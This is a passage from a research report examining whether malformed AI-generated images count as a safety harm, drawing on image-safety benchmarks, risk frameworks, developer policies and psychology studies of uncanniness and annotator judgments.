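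- **Terrifying content** shows exaggerated, grotesque or distorted figures "designed to provoke fear, shock, or horror". Read literally, this excludes artifacts, because nobody designed them to frighten anyone.
- **Other disturbing content** is anything "evoking discomfort without explicit violence or gore". The examples include decay, infestation, excrement and the clusters of small holes that upset some people. There is no requirement that anyone intended the effect.

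The annotators' reasons for their labels make the second definition look even more like a description of malformed output. For about 17 percent of the items under "other disturbing content", annotators cited enlarged, distorted or misplaced organs or bodily features. For another 16 percent, they cited bizarre objects that resemble living things, including "unnatural hybrids". A dancer with a backwards head fits the first group, and a dog with human arms fits the second.

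Someone who wants to count malformed outputs as safety failures could therefore cite this benchmark as a precedent, though a fairly weak one. The definition has no threshold beyond discomfort, so it would cover a mildly creepy hand as well as a melting infant. Zhang and colleagues also wrote it to classify pictures that users had asked for, and they give no sign of having considered images that turn out disturbing by accident.

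### Why the tests contain so few accidents

Safety benchmarks test how a model responds to particular kinds of requests, so their designers have good reasons to remove accidentally garbled pictures, which make the results hard to interpret. Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts from an existing collection of toxic text but dropped them because the pictures came out unnatural and full of random letters. Qu and colleagues also found that some of the 4chan prompts gave poor or unnatural images, so they kept only the 500 prompts whose pictures best matched the words.

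*T2I-RiskyPrompt* argues that earlier prompt collections are unreliable for evaluating safety because their prompts often produce risky images through unclear wording and the randomness of generators. To build its own collection, the paper used a language model to rewrite each prompt so that it stated the risky content clearly, then generated pictures and discarded any prompt whose pictures lacked that content.

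Their scoring method also keeps artifacts from counting. For each prompt, an automatic judge gets a description of the risky elements the picture is supposed to contain and checks only whether they are there. If the prompt were for a rotting zombie and the generator drew a man with two left hands, the judge would record the picture as safe because it contains no zombie.

This makes sense for a test of requested horror, but a model's score in the disturbing category is therefore almost no guide to how often it produces malformed output. Zhang and colleagues tested eight generators and concluded that more capable ones tend to be riskier, probably because they follow instructions better. Averaged over all 14 subcategories, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the risky content for 79 percent of prompts, and the much newer Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 92 percent. Better generators also usually produce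 fewer artifacts, so an upgrade could make a model look less safe on this benchmark even though users would see far fewer malformed bodies.

The trend is weaker for disturbing content. The old model already produced terrifying content for 85 percent of the relevant prompts, and PixArt, one of the less capable models in the comparison, did so for 95 percent.

PixArt's results also suggest that its developers cared much more about nudity than about horror. When prompted for explicit pornography, the model produced it only 21 percent of the time. *T2ISafety*, which uses different prompts and a different judge, found the same contrast, with 96 percent of PixArt's images safe in the sexual category but only 15 percent in the disturbing one. Disturbing content had the lowest safety rate of the six kinds of toxicity for ten of the twelve models with detailed results. Either most developers don't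 regard grotesque pictures as much of a problem, or they haven't tried to prevent them.

All four of these research benchmarks include a disturbing or shocking category, so none is a precedent for leaving it out. But none of them tests for unrequested distortions. Pang and colleagues' "Distorted/Weird" category for generated videos is unusual in naming distortion itself.

### General lists of AI risks

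Lists that cover AI more broadly provide less guidance on disturbing content. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, defamation and sexual content, but none for shocking or grotesque material. The first version tested chatbots that produce text, so the omission is weak evidence about how its designers would treat pictures.

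The generative AI risk profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, NIST AI 600-1, also covers image generators. Two of its twelve risks, violent or hateful content and obscene, degrading or abusive content, come close to covering disturbing images. The examples given for the second are synthetic images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without the subject's consent. The objection to those images concerns the people in them, so it doesn't apply to an image artifact.

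NIST also lists "confabulation", which means confidently presented false content that may mislead people. A six-fingered hand in a generated image is also an error, but it misleads hardly anyone and, if anything, helps viewers recognize that the image is fake.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers began in 2024 by combining dozens of earlier lists, has two categories that might include a malformed output. Exposure to toxic content extends to "inappropriate" material, and lack of capability or robustness covers systems that fail to work reliably. The second seems the more natural fit, and it is consistent with the argument of Raji and colleagues that malfunctions belong on a list of risks. However, that category mainly covers failures with significant consequences, and a briefly unpleasant picture rarely has any.

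### Developers' rules and safety reports

The research benchmarks focus on users' requests partly because they build on developers' policies. Li and colleagues based their categories on regulations and on the policies of companies including OpenAI, Midjourney, Stability AI and Google. Zhang and colleagues drew on seven developers' policies. These policies set rules for what users do, so a user who accidentally gets an image with a malformed hand hasn't broken them.

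One of those seven documents, the 2022 model card for the first version of Stable Diffusion, covers both disturbing images and malformed people but doesn't connect them. Its section on misuse tells people not to intentionally create images that others "would foreseeably find disturbing, distressing, or offensive". Its section on limitations warns that "Faces and people in general may not be generated properly".

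Companies have set different rules for horror that users request. OpenAI's 2022 rules for DALL-E barred shocking content along with violence and hate. Midjourney's community guidelines have asked users to avoid gore and visually shocking or disturbing content, which would rule out much ordinary horror art if moderators applied it literally. The general usage policies that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 are closer to a rule based on audience and severity, because they have no separate ban on shocking pictures for adults but forbid exposing minors to graphic violence.

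Developers' reports on their own models follow the same division. When OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, its system card, a document describing a model's risks and safeguards, gave safety results for nudity, self-harm, violence and gore, political persuasion, and extremism or hate. A bloodless clip of a dancer with her head on backwards would not fit any of these categories. OpenAI did discuss distortion in the launch announcement, saying that earlier video models would morph objects to satisfy a prompt, but it presented Sora 2's improvement as better simulation of the physical world, not as a safety gain.

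The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Closest category | Requested horror | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, from Schramowski and colleagues | Shocking images | Included | Treated as a quality problem |
| *Unsafe Diffusion*, from Qu and colleagues | Disturbing | Included | Rarely flagged in practice |
| *T2ISafety*, from Li and colleagues | Disturbing (horror, gross) | Included | Not mentioned, but "gross" could cover some |
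| *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, from Zhang and colleagues | Terrifying content; other disturbing content | Included | Fit the second definition, but scoring ignores them |
| AILuminate, first version | None | Not included | Not included |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content | Only if violent, hateful, obscene or abusive | Not included |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Toxic content; lack of capability or robustness | Possibly, as toxic content | Possibly, as a lack of capability |
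| Stable Diffusion model card, 2022 | Misuse; limitations | Discouraged as misuse | Listed as a limitation |
| Sora 2 system card, 2025 | Violence and gore | Only if violent or gory | No safety category |

These documents, particularly those written for image generators, often classify requested horror as a safety matter. They usually either omit artifacts or classify them as a quality problem. The separation may be partly habit, but it is useful in practice because the two problems need different remedies. A developer can reduce requested horror by making its model refuse more prompts, but that would not help the user who asked for a chicken dance, whose request was fine and who needs a better picture.

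## Laboratory experiments on uncanniness and perceived threat

Psychologists began measuring reactions to slightly wrong faces and bodies in earnest around 2005. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether malformed pictures unsettle people, and by how much. Hardly any of the experiments used images from modern AI generators. Most used photographs of robots, computer-animated characters, or faces that the researchers had distorted themselves, so applying the results to AI artifacts requires some extrapolation.

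Much of this research tests a hypothesis that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori published in 1970. Mori supposed that people feel more affinity for a robot the more human it looks, until it looks almost human. Affinity then falls below zero, and people get a cold, eerie feeling. It recovers as the robot becomes indistinguishable from a healthy person. On a graph of affinity against human likeness, this dip is the "uncanny valley". Mori drew a steeper valley for things that move, so if he was right, malformed videos should be eerier than malformed stills. He based the curve on his own experience and had no data.

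### How strong the effect is

*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 measurements from 72 studies into one estimate of the uncanny valley effect. The estimate was a Hedges' g of 1.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22.

Hedges' g is the gap between two average ratings, divided by how much the ratings typically vary:

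g = (average rating of A − average rating of B) / standard deviation

A correction then shrinks the result by about 1 percent in a study with 64 participants. If ordinary faces had an average eeriness rating of 30 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, a g of 1.01 would put the average for almost-human faces at about 50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 84 percent of the ratings for almost-human faces would be above the average for ordinary ones.

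Researchers conventionally call any g above 0.8 "large", but this doesn't mean that anyone was badly upset. The statistic measures the difference between two average ratings relative to how much the ratings vary, so a small difference can produce a large g. If ordinary faces averaged 5 out of 100 and almost-human faces averaged 8, with a standard deviation of 3, g would be about 1.

The studies most similar to malformed AI outputs distorted faces until they no longer looked real. This technique had the largest effect of any (g = 1.46), but only four papers used it, and the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.24, so the true effect could be moderate or very large. Studies with pictures of animals also found a large effect (g = 1.94), again from only a few experiments.

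These figures are probably too high. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise measurements, g fell from about 1 to 0.68. A separate check of the statistical significance levels suggested that the effect is real. An effect of 0.68 is still substantial and would put about three quarters of the ratings for almost-human faces above the ordinary average.

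Diel and colleagues also left out studies whose pictures had obvious editing faults, such as a face with two sets of hair. They advise researchers who blend two pictures to avoid "strange or ghostly artifacts", which might look eerie for reasons unrelated to human likeness. This is sensible for testing Mori's curve, but it removes the pictures that most resemble AI artifacts. Designers of safety benchmarks discard garbled pictures for similar reasons, so neither field has studied them much.

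*Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs also published in 2022, pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated real robots for human likeness and likability. People liked robots more as they looked more human, until the curve flattened about three quarters of the way along the scale, and it never dropped. This doesn't contradict the other meta-analysis, because almost no robot scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, so there were hardly any data where the valley should be. Mara and colleagues say they can neither confirm nor reject the valley. They found no sign that movement changed the shape of the curve, although only 19 of their 131 sets of ratings were for robots that didn't move.

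Experiments with carefully matched faces give Mori's hypothesis less support. Kätsyri, de Gelder and Takala's *Virtual Faces Evoke Only a Weak Uncanny Valley Effect* (2019) describes three experiments with painted and computer-generated faces that ranged from artificial to realistic. For the most part, the less realistic a face was, the eerier it looked, a pattern the paper calls an "uncanny slope". The computer-generated faces showed a slight valley, but people disliked the least human faces much more than the ones in the valley. An earlier review, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues' *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (2015), described the evidence for the valley as inconsistent.

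Mori's exact curve is therefore doubtful. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that distorting a realistic face makes it eerie, and that claim is enough for an argument about artifacts.

### What happens as a face gets more distorted

Diel and Lewis (2022) tested this claim directly in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*. They chose ten celebrities, five known mainly in Britain and five known mainly in Germany. They distorted each face in four steps, moving the eyes further apart and the mouth further down. Sixty-six British and German participants rated every version from 0 to 100 for how eerie, creepy, strange and repulsive it looked.

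Uncanniness rose with each step, faster when participants knew the celebrity and more slowly when the face was upside down, which makes it harder to see how the features relate to one another. In a separate task, participants could tell two versions of a face apart more easily when it was familiar and upright. Diel and Lewis conclude that knowing a face well makes people better at noticing what is wrong with it, and that noticing these flaws makes the face uncanny.

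A second experiment, with 42 people, added stylized portraits and cartoon characters. The cartoons needed much more distortion to look uncanny. For two-dimensional characters, even strong distortion had a reliable effect only when the character was well known, like Homer Simpson, and shown upright. A photorealistic dancer with a warped face should therefore be more disturbing than an obscure cartoon with the same fault, but a famous character may be an exception. All participants were adults, and children may respond differently.

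Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, propose to replace Mori's curve with a simpler rule. They had 120 students rate real, cartoon, drawn, computer-generated and robot faces at five levels of distortion. They also measured how specialized people are in seeing each type of face, using the fact that turning a face upside down makes it harder to recognize. The bigger this handicap, the more specialized the viewer. In simplified form, the rule is:

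U = a + bD + cS + kDS

U is uncanniness, D is distortion, S is specialization, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the ratings. One more step of distortion adds b + kS to the uncanniness. Because k is positive, the same distortion adds more uncanniness to a type of face that people are specialized in. An uncanny valley appears only when someone plots robots, cartoons and distorted human faces on a single graph, and is not part of the rule itself.

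The new model improved modestly on Mori's curve. It accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 43 percent for a valley-shaped curve, though it also used more variables. Its main advantage is that it can cover things other than people, such as animals and buildings.

In both papers, the most distorted versions of realistic faces were the most uncanny. Diel and Lewis expect uncanniness to stop increasing once a face is so garbled that nobody sees it as a face. Image generators sometimes produce faces this garbled, but Diel and Lewis didn't test any.

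### Why distortions look uncanny

Researchers disagree about what causes uncanniness, and the cause affects how seriously to take the feeling. If uncanniness is a way of detecting danger, it might deserve some weight as a warning, but if it is only a side effect of being good at recognizing faces, it is closer to the annoyance a musician feels at a wrong note.

In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested nine kinds of theory in one experiment by asking 136 people online to rate 50 pictures. Some showed ordinary human faces, cats and houses. Others showed the same subjects with the eyes and mouths of the faces, or the doors and windows of the houses, turned upside down. The rest showed faces with extreme proportions, diseased body parts, people with severe facial disfigurement, and greebles, which are computer-generated objects with a body and a few protruding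 parts that psychologists use because hardly anyone has seen them before.

On a 100-point scale, turning the features upside down raised eeriness ratings by 49 points for human faces, 31 for cats and 13 for houses. Extreme proportions raised the ratings for human faces by 55 points. These are large changes in raw ratings, which can't be inferred from the standardized effect size g alone.

Diel and MacDorman chose nine comparisons, and the theories made different predictions for eight of them. All nine showed a significant difference, and Diel and MacDorman then counted how many of these differences each theory had predicted. The table gives the scores for the main theories, with an example of a malformed output that would fit each explanation.

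| Explanation | What supposedly causes uncanniness | Malformed output that fits | Differences predicted, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the familiar | A wrong arrangement of parts that the viewer knows well | A dancer with a backwards head | 8 |
| Threat detection, including pathogen avoidance | Signs of infection or other danger | A face that seems to be rotting | 7 |
| Mismatched features | Parts that belong to different kinds of thing | A dog with human arms | 6 |
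| Avoidance of novelty | Something that fits no known category | A creature nobody can identify | 5 |
| Category ambiguity | Doubt about whether something is human, alive or real | A figure that might be a person or a doll | 3 |

The scores are a rough guide at best. Several of the comparisons overlap, and a different set of nine would have produced a different ranking, as Diel and MacDorman acknowledge. A version of category ambiguity that gives special weight to the boundary between human and nonhuman scored 5 instead of 3.

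Pathogen avoidance is the theory that people evolved to recoil from signs of contagious disease. It correctly predicted that diseased body parts would look eerie, but it doesn't explain why altered houses did too, since houses can't get diseases. Diel and Lewis add that a disease should look equally alarming on a celebrity and on a stranger, whereas their participants reacted more strongly to distorted celebrities. This argument goes a little too far, because strangers also became more uncanny as they were distorted, though less steeply. Fear of disease could still be part of the explanation.

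Category ambiguity explains the results less well. If uncanniness came from doubt about what something is, it should jump at the point where a face stops looking human. In the celebrity experiment it rose gradually, and a slightly altered photograph of a television presenter still clearly showed a person. Many artifacts also leave no doubt about what is depicted. A viewer who sees six fingers knows that the picture is meant to show a hand.

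The evidence that mismatched features cause uncanniness is mixed. In a 2015 review, Kätsyri and colleagues favoured mismatch as one cause, but in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, experiments that swapped features between different kinds of face showed no reliable effect.

The most persuasive evidence for deviation from the familiar comes from training people to be experts in something new. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, trained 21 students to recognize individual greebles for about an hour a day over five days. Another 24 students had no training. Both groups then rated how uncanny they found normal greebles and distorted ones, whose parts the researchers had moved around. Trained students found the distorted greebles much more uncanny than the normal ones, by 1.2 standard deviations, while untrained students found them no more uncanny.

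People could not have evolved a specific fear of malformed greebles, so the students must have acquired the reaction during the week. Greebles look somewhat like animals, and Diel and Lewis concede that this may have contributed. If their account is right, the uncanniness of an artifact depends partly on what the viewer has spent time looking at, and a single severity threshold for every audience would suit some people poorly.

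In the test of nine theories, participants rated photographs of people with severe facial disfigurement about 52 points eerier than other faces, almost the same as the 55 points for artificially distorted faces. This should worry anyone who wants to define a safety category by how eerie pictures look, because a photograph of a disfigured person is not unsafe. A filter trained on eeriness ratings might remove such photographs, which would be much worse than letting through a few distorted faces.

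### AI-generated food and faces

Food is one of the few subjects on which researchers have tested flawed AI images directly. In the main experiment of a 2025 study in the journal *Appetite*, 95 people rated 38 AI-generated pictures of food for eeriness, warmth and realism, according to Government Technology's *Why do AI-generated images of food make people uneasy*. Some pictures looked realistic, some slightly imperfect and some plainly unrealistic, while others showed rotten food.

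PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Food Images Can Make People Feel Uncomfortable* (2025) reports that people found AI-generated images of slightly imperfect food the most unsettling, and found both realistic and very unrealistic food more pleasant. This looks like Mori's uncanny valley with realism in place of human likeness. It also supports the suspicion that slightly flawed output can disturb people more than badly flawed output.

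In the same study, people with more food neophobia, a reluctance to eat unfamiliar things, were more likely to find the imperfect pictures unsettling. How easily food disgusted someone made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the pathogen-avoidance explanation, because squeamish people should have reacted most if the pictures looked contaminated. But 95 people is a small sample for detecting such differences, and avoiding unfamiliar food can itself protect people from poison. The result is consistent with people being unsettled by deviation from the familiar, but it doesn't rule out a response to danger.

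The University of Oxford (2024) announced an experiment in which participants who didn't know where the pictures came from rated AI-generated images of food as more appetizing than real ones. When they knew, they tended to rate the two equally. The unease in the *Appetite* study therefore probably came from visible flaws in the images rather than from the use of AI.

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had 223 people rate the trustworthiness of real faces and of faces generated by StyleGAN2. The synthetic faces scored slightly higher, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 4.48. A synthetic face without obvious flaws evidently needn't be uncanny. But as in the experiments described above, the researchers had deliberately excluded faces with obvious artifacts, so the study doesn't show how people react to those.

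There is less direct evidence on video. Diel and colleagues found a reliable effect in experiments that distorted the way figures moved. Diel and Lewis also cite a 2023 experiment in which badly synchronized facial expressions looked more uncanny, whether the face belonged to a human, an android or a virtual character. A generated face could therefore plausibly disturb people by moving wrongly, even if every frame looked normal. Nobody seems to have compared that feeling with the one caused by a still picture of a fused hand.

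### What people do when a picture unnerves them

The uncanny reaction happens very quickly. Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, showed 41 people a series of human and robot faces, some for three seconds and some for 50 milliseconds. The uncanny effect was similar at both durations, so users would feel it before they could press a skip button.

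It is harder to find out whether people mind the feeling enough to act on it. The closest behavioural evidence comes from *Understanding the Uncanny* (Strait, Floerke and colleagues, 2017), in which 72 people, most of them students, viewed 60 photographs for up to 12 seconds each. Participants could press a key to remove a photograph, but the screen then stayed blank for the rest of the 12 seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by pressing it.

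Ten photographs showed mechanical-looking robots and ten showed ordinary people. The other 40 showed what the researchers called highly humanlike agents: very realistic robots, robots with a human head on a mechanical body, people with artificial limbs, and people wearing contact lenses that turned the whole eye black.

| | Mechanical robots | Highly humanlike agents | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
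| Average eeriness rating | 2.50 | 5.05 | 1.26 |
| Viewings that participants ended early | 30% | 38% | 37% |
| Ended because the picture unnerved them | 11% | 48% | 3% |
| Ended out of boredom | 74% | 36% | 83% |

The last two rows are shares of the viewings that participants ended, and cover only the 39 people who ended at least one viewing in every group.

Participants found the humanlike agents far eerier than ordinary people, yet removed the two at almost the same rate. They removed ordinary people out of boredom, and humanlike agents largely because participants felt unnerved. If being unnerved accounted for 48 percent of removals across all participants, it ended about 18 percent of the viewings of humanlike agents (48 percent of the 38 percent that ended early). When participants looked for the full 12 seconds, it was usually because they were interested.

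Eeriness and avoidance diverged most clearly for people with artificial limbs. Participants rated them much eerier than ordinary people (4.50 against 1.26) but removed their photographs less often (in 27 percent of viewings against 37 percent). They removed photographs of black-eyed people in 48 percent of viewings and robots with mismatched heads in 46 percent. A high eeriness rating can therefore mean either that people want something off their screen or that they want a better look. The viral clip of the gymnast may have benefited from people wanting a better look.

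Strait and colleagues used photographs of real robots and people, so a developer can't use these percentages to predict how many users would close a malformed video. Participants had also agreed to look at a series of odd pictures, unlike someone who asked for a video of a chicken dance. Surprise might make an artifact seem worse or funnier.

The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues suggests that behaviour is generally a less reliable sign of uncanniness than ratings. Across several studies, uncanny figures had no significant effect on how often people ended a viewing or how much money they entrusted to a figure in a game. However, people did spend less time looking at uncanny figures when researchers measured viewing time directly. Diel and Lewis report that no known brain or bodily response occurs consistently across different kinds of uncanny pictures, so researchers can't currently use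 one to check what participants tell them.

A greater difficulty is that these experiments typically record only the first few seconds of a reaction. Participants see a face, rate it with a slider and move on to the next. Researchers don't usually ask the next day whether the face disturbed anyone's sleep, so the ratings can't distinguish transient distress from psychological injury. Measures of general anxiety, which might be a better sign of lasting trouble than eeriness ratings, showed no reliable effect in the meta-analysis.

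The samples also leave out many of the people a safety team would worry about most. Diel and colleagues excluded studies restricted to particular groups, such as autistic people, and Mara and colleagues required samples without psychological disorders. Most participants in the experiments above were students or other consenting adults. Their ratings are good evidence that artifacts can be briefly unpleasant for typical viewers, but provide almost no evidence of how someone with severe anxiety would react.

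### Creepiness and false alarms

People often describe uncanny pictures as threatening. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, a scale built from words such as "threatening", "eerie" and "harmless" produced the largest effect of any set of ratings. This is odd, because a picture of a distorted face can't hurt anyone the way an attacker or an infection can.

Francis McAndrew and Sara Koehnke argue in *On the Nature of Creepiness* (2016) that creepiness is anxiety about whether there is anything to fear. A mugger with a knife is frightening but not creepy, since the danger is obvious, whereas a stranger who stands too close and smiles at the wrong moments is creepy because he might be dangerous or merely awkward. The feeling keeps people alert while they work out whether he is a threat.

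To test the idea, they surveyed 1,341 people online about what makes someone creepy. Respondents associated creepiness with unpredictable behaviour and odd nonverbal signals, and they rated clown as the creepiest occupation. The results fit the theory, but they are opinions about people, and the researchers didn't vary how ambiguous a threat was to test whether ambiguity causes creepiness.

The theory might apply to artifacts if a viewer is briefly unsure whether a twisted limb is an injury. The feeling should then fade once the viewer realizes that a program drew the limb badly. Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same malformed picture with and without an explanation. But many artifacts, such as a sixth finger, are clearly not dangerous, and for these the better explanation seems to be that the hand doesn't look the way people expect.

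Even if uncanniness evolved to detect threats, it could be a false alarm nearly every time. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke-detector principle in a 2001 paper. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that ignored burnt toast might also miss a fire. Nesse argues that natural selection shaped defences such as pain, vomiting and panic in the same way, so they often occur when nothing is wrong.

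A small calculation shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and a predator causes 10 of them. Running away uses 1 unit of energy and always works. Staying put when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 500 units on average, through injury or death.

- If the animal runs every time, it loses 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units.
- If it never runs, it loses 10 × 500 = 5,000 units.

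Running every time saves 4,000 units, although 990 of the 1,000 alarms, or 99 percent, are false. More generally, it pays to respond whenever

p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L,

where p is the probability of danger, L is the loss from ignoring a real danger and c is the cost of responding. Here c / L is 1 / 500, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.2 percent. Someone who watches it bolt learns only that the chance seemed higher than that.

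A person's feeling of threat is weak evidence of danger for the same reason. It is even weaker evidence when the person is looking at a generated picture, because the alarm would have evolved long before screens and can't distinguish a picture of a figure with a backwards head from a real one. If Diel and Lewis are right that uncanniness comes from expertise, it may never have been a danger alarm. On either view, a tester can't infer from a high "threatening" score that an output puts anyone at risk of anything beyond the feeling itself.

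False alarms still have a downside. Each one in the calculation uses a unit of energy, and a large video service might set off a great many. Each would also count as harm under the York group's broad definition of psychological harm. The smoke-detector principle can't be used to refute that definition, because it concerns whether an alarm is accurate, not how unpleasant it is. Nesse regards many panic attacks as false alarms, and they can be disabling for people with panic disorder. But a panic attack is far more intense than anything these experiments recorded, and a moment's unease at a warped face is much closer to the annoyance of a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast.

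## How people label distorted AI images when asked about safety

The laboratory experiments asked people how eerie a face looked. Safety teams ask whether an output is harmful, and someone could easily find a picture eerie but harmless. Two studies give some idea of how people respond to distortion when asked about safety. In one, annotators had no label for distortion but brought it up themselves. In the other, the researchers provided a label for it, which became the largest category.

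### Glitches in a study with no label for them

Wang and colleagues studied how annotators explain their safety ratings. They recruited 637 people online, each of whom judged about 50 AI-generated pictures from a set of 1,000. The pictures came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to get image generators to produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Of the 1,000 pictures, 450 were chosen for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence, so any distortions were incidental.

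Annotators saw each picture with its prompt. They rated how "harmful or offensive" they found it, estimated how other people would rate it, and gave a reason. They could choose violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, or some other harm, or answer that they hadn't understood the picture or that it wasn't harmful. None of these options mentioned distortion, so someone who objected to a mangled face had to pick "other" and explain why, or choose an ill-fitting category such as violence.

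Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) released the same ratings as a data set called DIVE in *Whose View of Safety?*, so the two papers are one body of evidence. The data set has 1,723 written explanations for "other", about 5 percent of the roughly 32,000 ratings. At most 5 percent of ratings, then, could be "other" responses about distortion, and the share is probably much smaller, since people must have used the option for many different complaints.

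The annotators who treated distortions as harmful had been reminded that they would see some. The appendix by Rastogi and colleagues describes a tutorial that covered image-quality problems, and the form let people answer "unsure" because the quality was bad. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to stress that the task gave no instructions about image quality, though nobody seems to have told the annotators how distortion should affect a harm rating.

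The annotators also left 5,372 optional comments. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, compared with 168 for confusion and 62 for sadness. Only 13 mentions used the word "disgust", although people also wrote "eww" and "yuk". Nearly half of the mentions of fear were about violent pictures. The next largest group was about pictures that the annotators had marked as not harmful, so a fair number of people called a picture both scary and harmless.

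The counts don't separate fear of a glitch from fear of, say, a gun pointed at a child. The paper reports that annotators "frequently" cited distortion but gives no number, so the evidence is limited to examples. Some annotators called distorted faces scary or disturbing, and one took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Another disliked a badly distorted picture of a boy because he appeared to be playing on the wrong side of some railings. Others found deformed clown faces "gross looking" or objected to merged bodies.

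Other annotators were unconcerned. One wrote that a picture was not harmful at all and that the man "just has a bit of a distorted face". Some distorted pictures made people laugh, and the phrase "just a strange pic" in the paper's title echoes how annotators described images they found odd.

These comments are good evidence that people reason about glitches in several ways, but they don't reliably show how common each way is. Only 17 percent of the ratings came with a comment, and a third of the annotators never left one. The 90 most frequent commenters, 14 percent of the annotators, wrote more than 20 comments each, which adds up to at least 35 percent of all comments. The researchers also started their search for themes with the pictures that had drawn the most comments, which were presumably more provocative.

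### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Each annotator rated harm twice, once for themselves and once for other people, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). Wang and colleagues report these averages:

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
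| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding. Rastogi and colleagues give averages about 10 percent higher for every group, probably because only the lower averages include the five harmless pictures that each annotator rated as an attention check. Adding five zeros to 50 ratings would produce almost exactly this difference, which doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

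Every group rated the pictures as more harmful to others than to themselves. About 79 percent of individual annotators gave higher average ratings for harm to others, and 11 percent did the reverse. Women and Black annotators had smaller gaps between the two ratings, mainly because they reported more harm to themselves. The difference between women's and men's ratings was nearly as large without the sexual and gender-related pictures, so it wasn't just a reaction to how the pictures portrayed women.

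If the annotators were typical of the "others" they had in mind, the two averages should be about equal. One explanation for the gap is that people tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect in 1983. But the annotators may also have been right. They were all adults in the United States or the United Kingdom who had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content, so they were probably harder to upset than the general public.

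The question didn't specify who the others were, so one annotator might have pictured a colleague and another a small child. Guesses about other people can also be badly wrong. For one picture whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every non-Black annotator chose unsafe and every Black annotator chose safe. This is a problem for using adult annotators to decide which malformed outputs would frighten toddlers, because the adults would be guessing about people very unlike themselves.

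The paper's account of how much annotators agreed is also confusing. It says they rated harm to themselves more consistently than harm to others, but the agreement scores, where higher means more agreement, are 0.568 for harm to self and 0.658 for harm to others. Either the sentence or the labels on the scores are wrong. The scores are plausible as printed, since people may share a rough idea of what upsets the public while differing more in what upsets them personally. Until someone corrects the discrepancy, the result is unreliable in either direction.

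### Disagreement between groups

Rastogi and colleagues designed DIVE to study disagreement. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each picture was rated by people from 20 to 30 of these combinations. Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is low partly because of how the researchers chose the pictures. Six people had already judged each one (the person who submitted it and five raters trained in safety policy), and the researchers gave priority to pictures on which these six were most evenly split. Ordinary pictures would probably cause less disagreement.

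Ratings differed modestly between groups. For harm to self, a woman's rating had a 0.55 probability of being higher than a man's, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, the largest ethnic difference, and only 0.503 for people aged 18 to 27 compared with those 44 and over. All three differences were smaller for harm to others.

The researchers also checked whether people agree more within their own group than with outsiders:

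group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

The highest value was about 1.38 (0.326 / 0.235), for Black raters aged 18 to 27. The difference is clear, but 0.326 is still low agreement, so two young Black raters would often disagree about the same picture. Most of the disagreement in DIVE is between people in the same demographic group.

The raters' group could still change whether a picture was flagged. Safety teams often ask only three to five people about each picture, so the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias pictures, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier analysis of what seems to be the same exercise, likewise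 found that group differences depend on the type of violation. It also found that the diverse raters' judgments differed substantially from those of trained experts.

Neither analysis treats distortion as a type of violation, so neither can establish whether, for example, women mind a fused hand more than men do. The clearest differences were over bias, where a viewer's background gives them relevant knowledge. That background is probably less help in judging a dancer whose head is on backwards. For malformed outputs, it is more useful to know that individuals differ so much, because if three of five raters call a melting face harmful, another five could easily reach the opposite verdict.

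### A study that supplied the label

Pang and colleagues gave people a label for distortion. They ran their prompts from 4chan and Lexica through a video generator called MagicTime, which produced 5,607 videos. They then removed duplicates and poorly generated clips, leaving 2,112. This filtering may well have removed some of the worst accidental failures.

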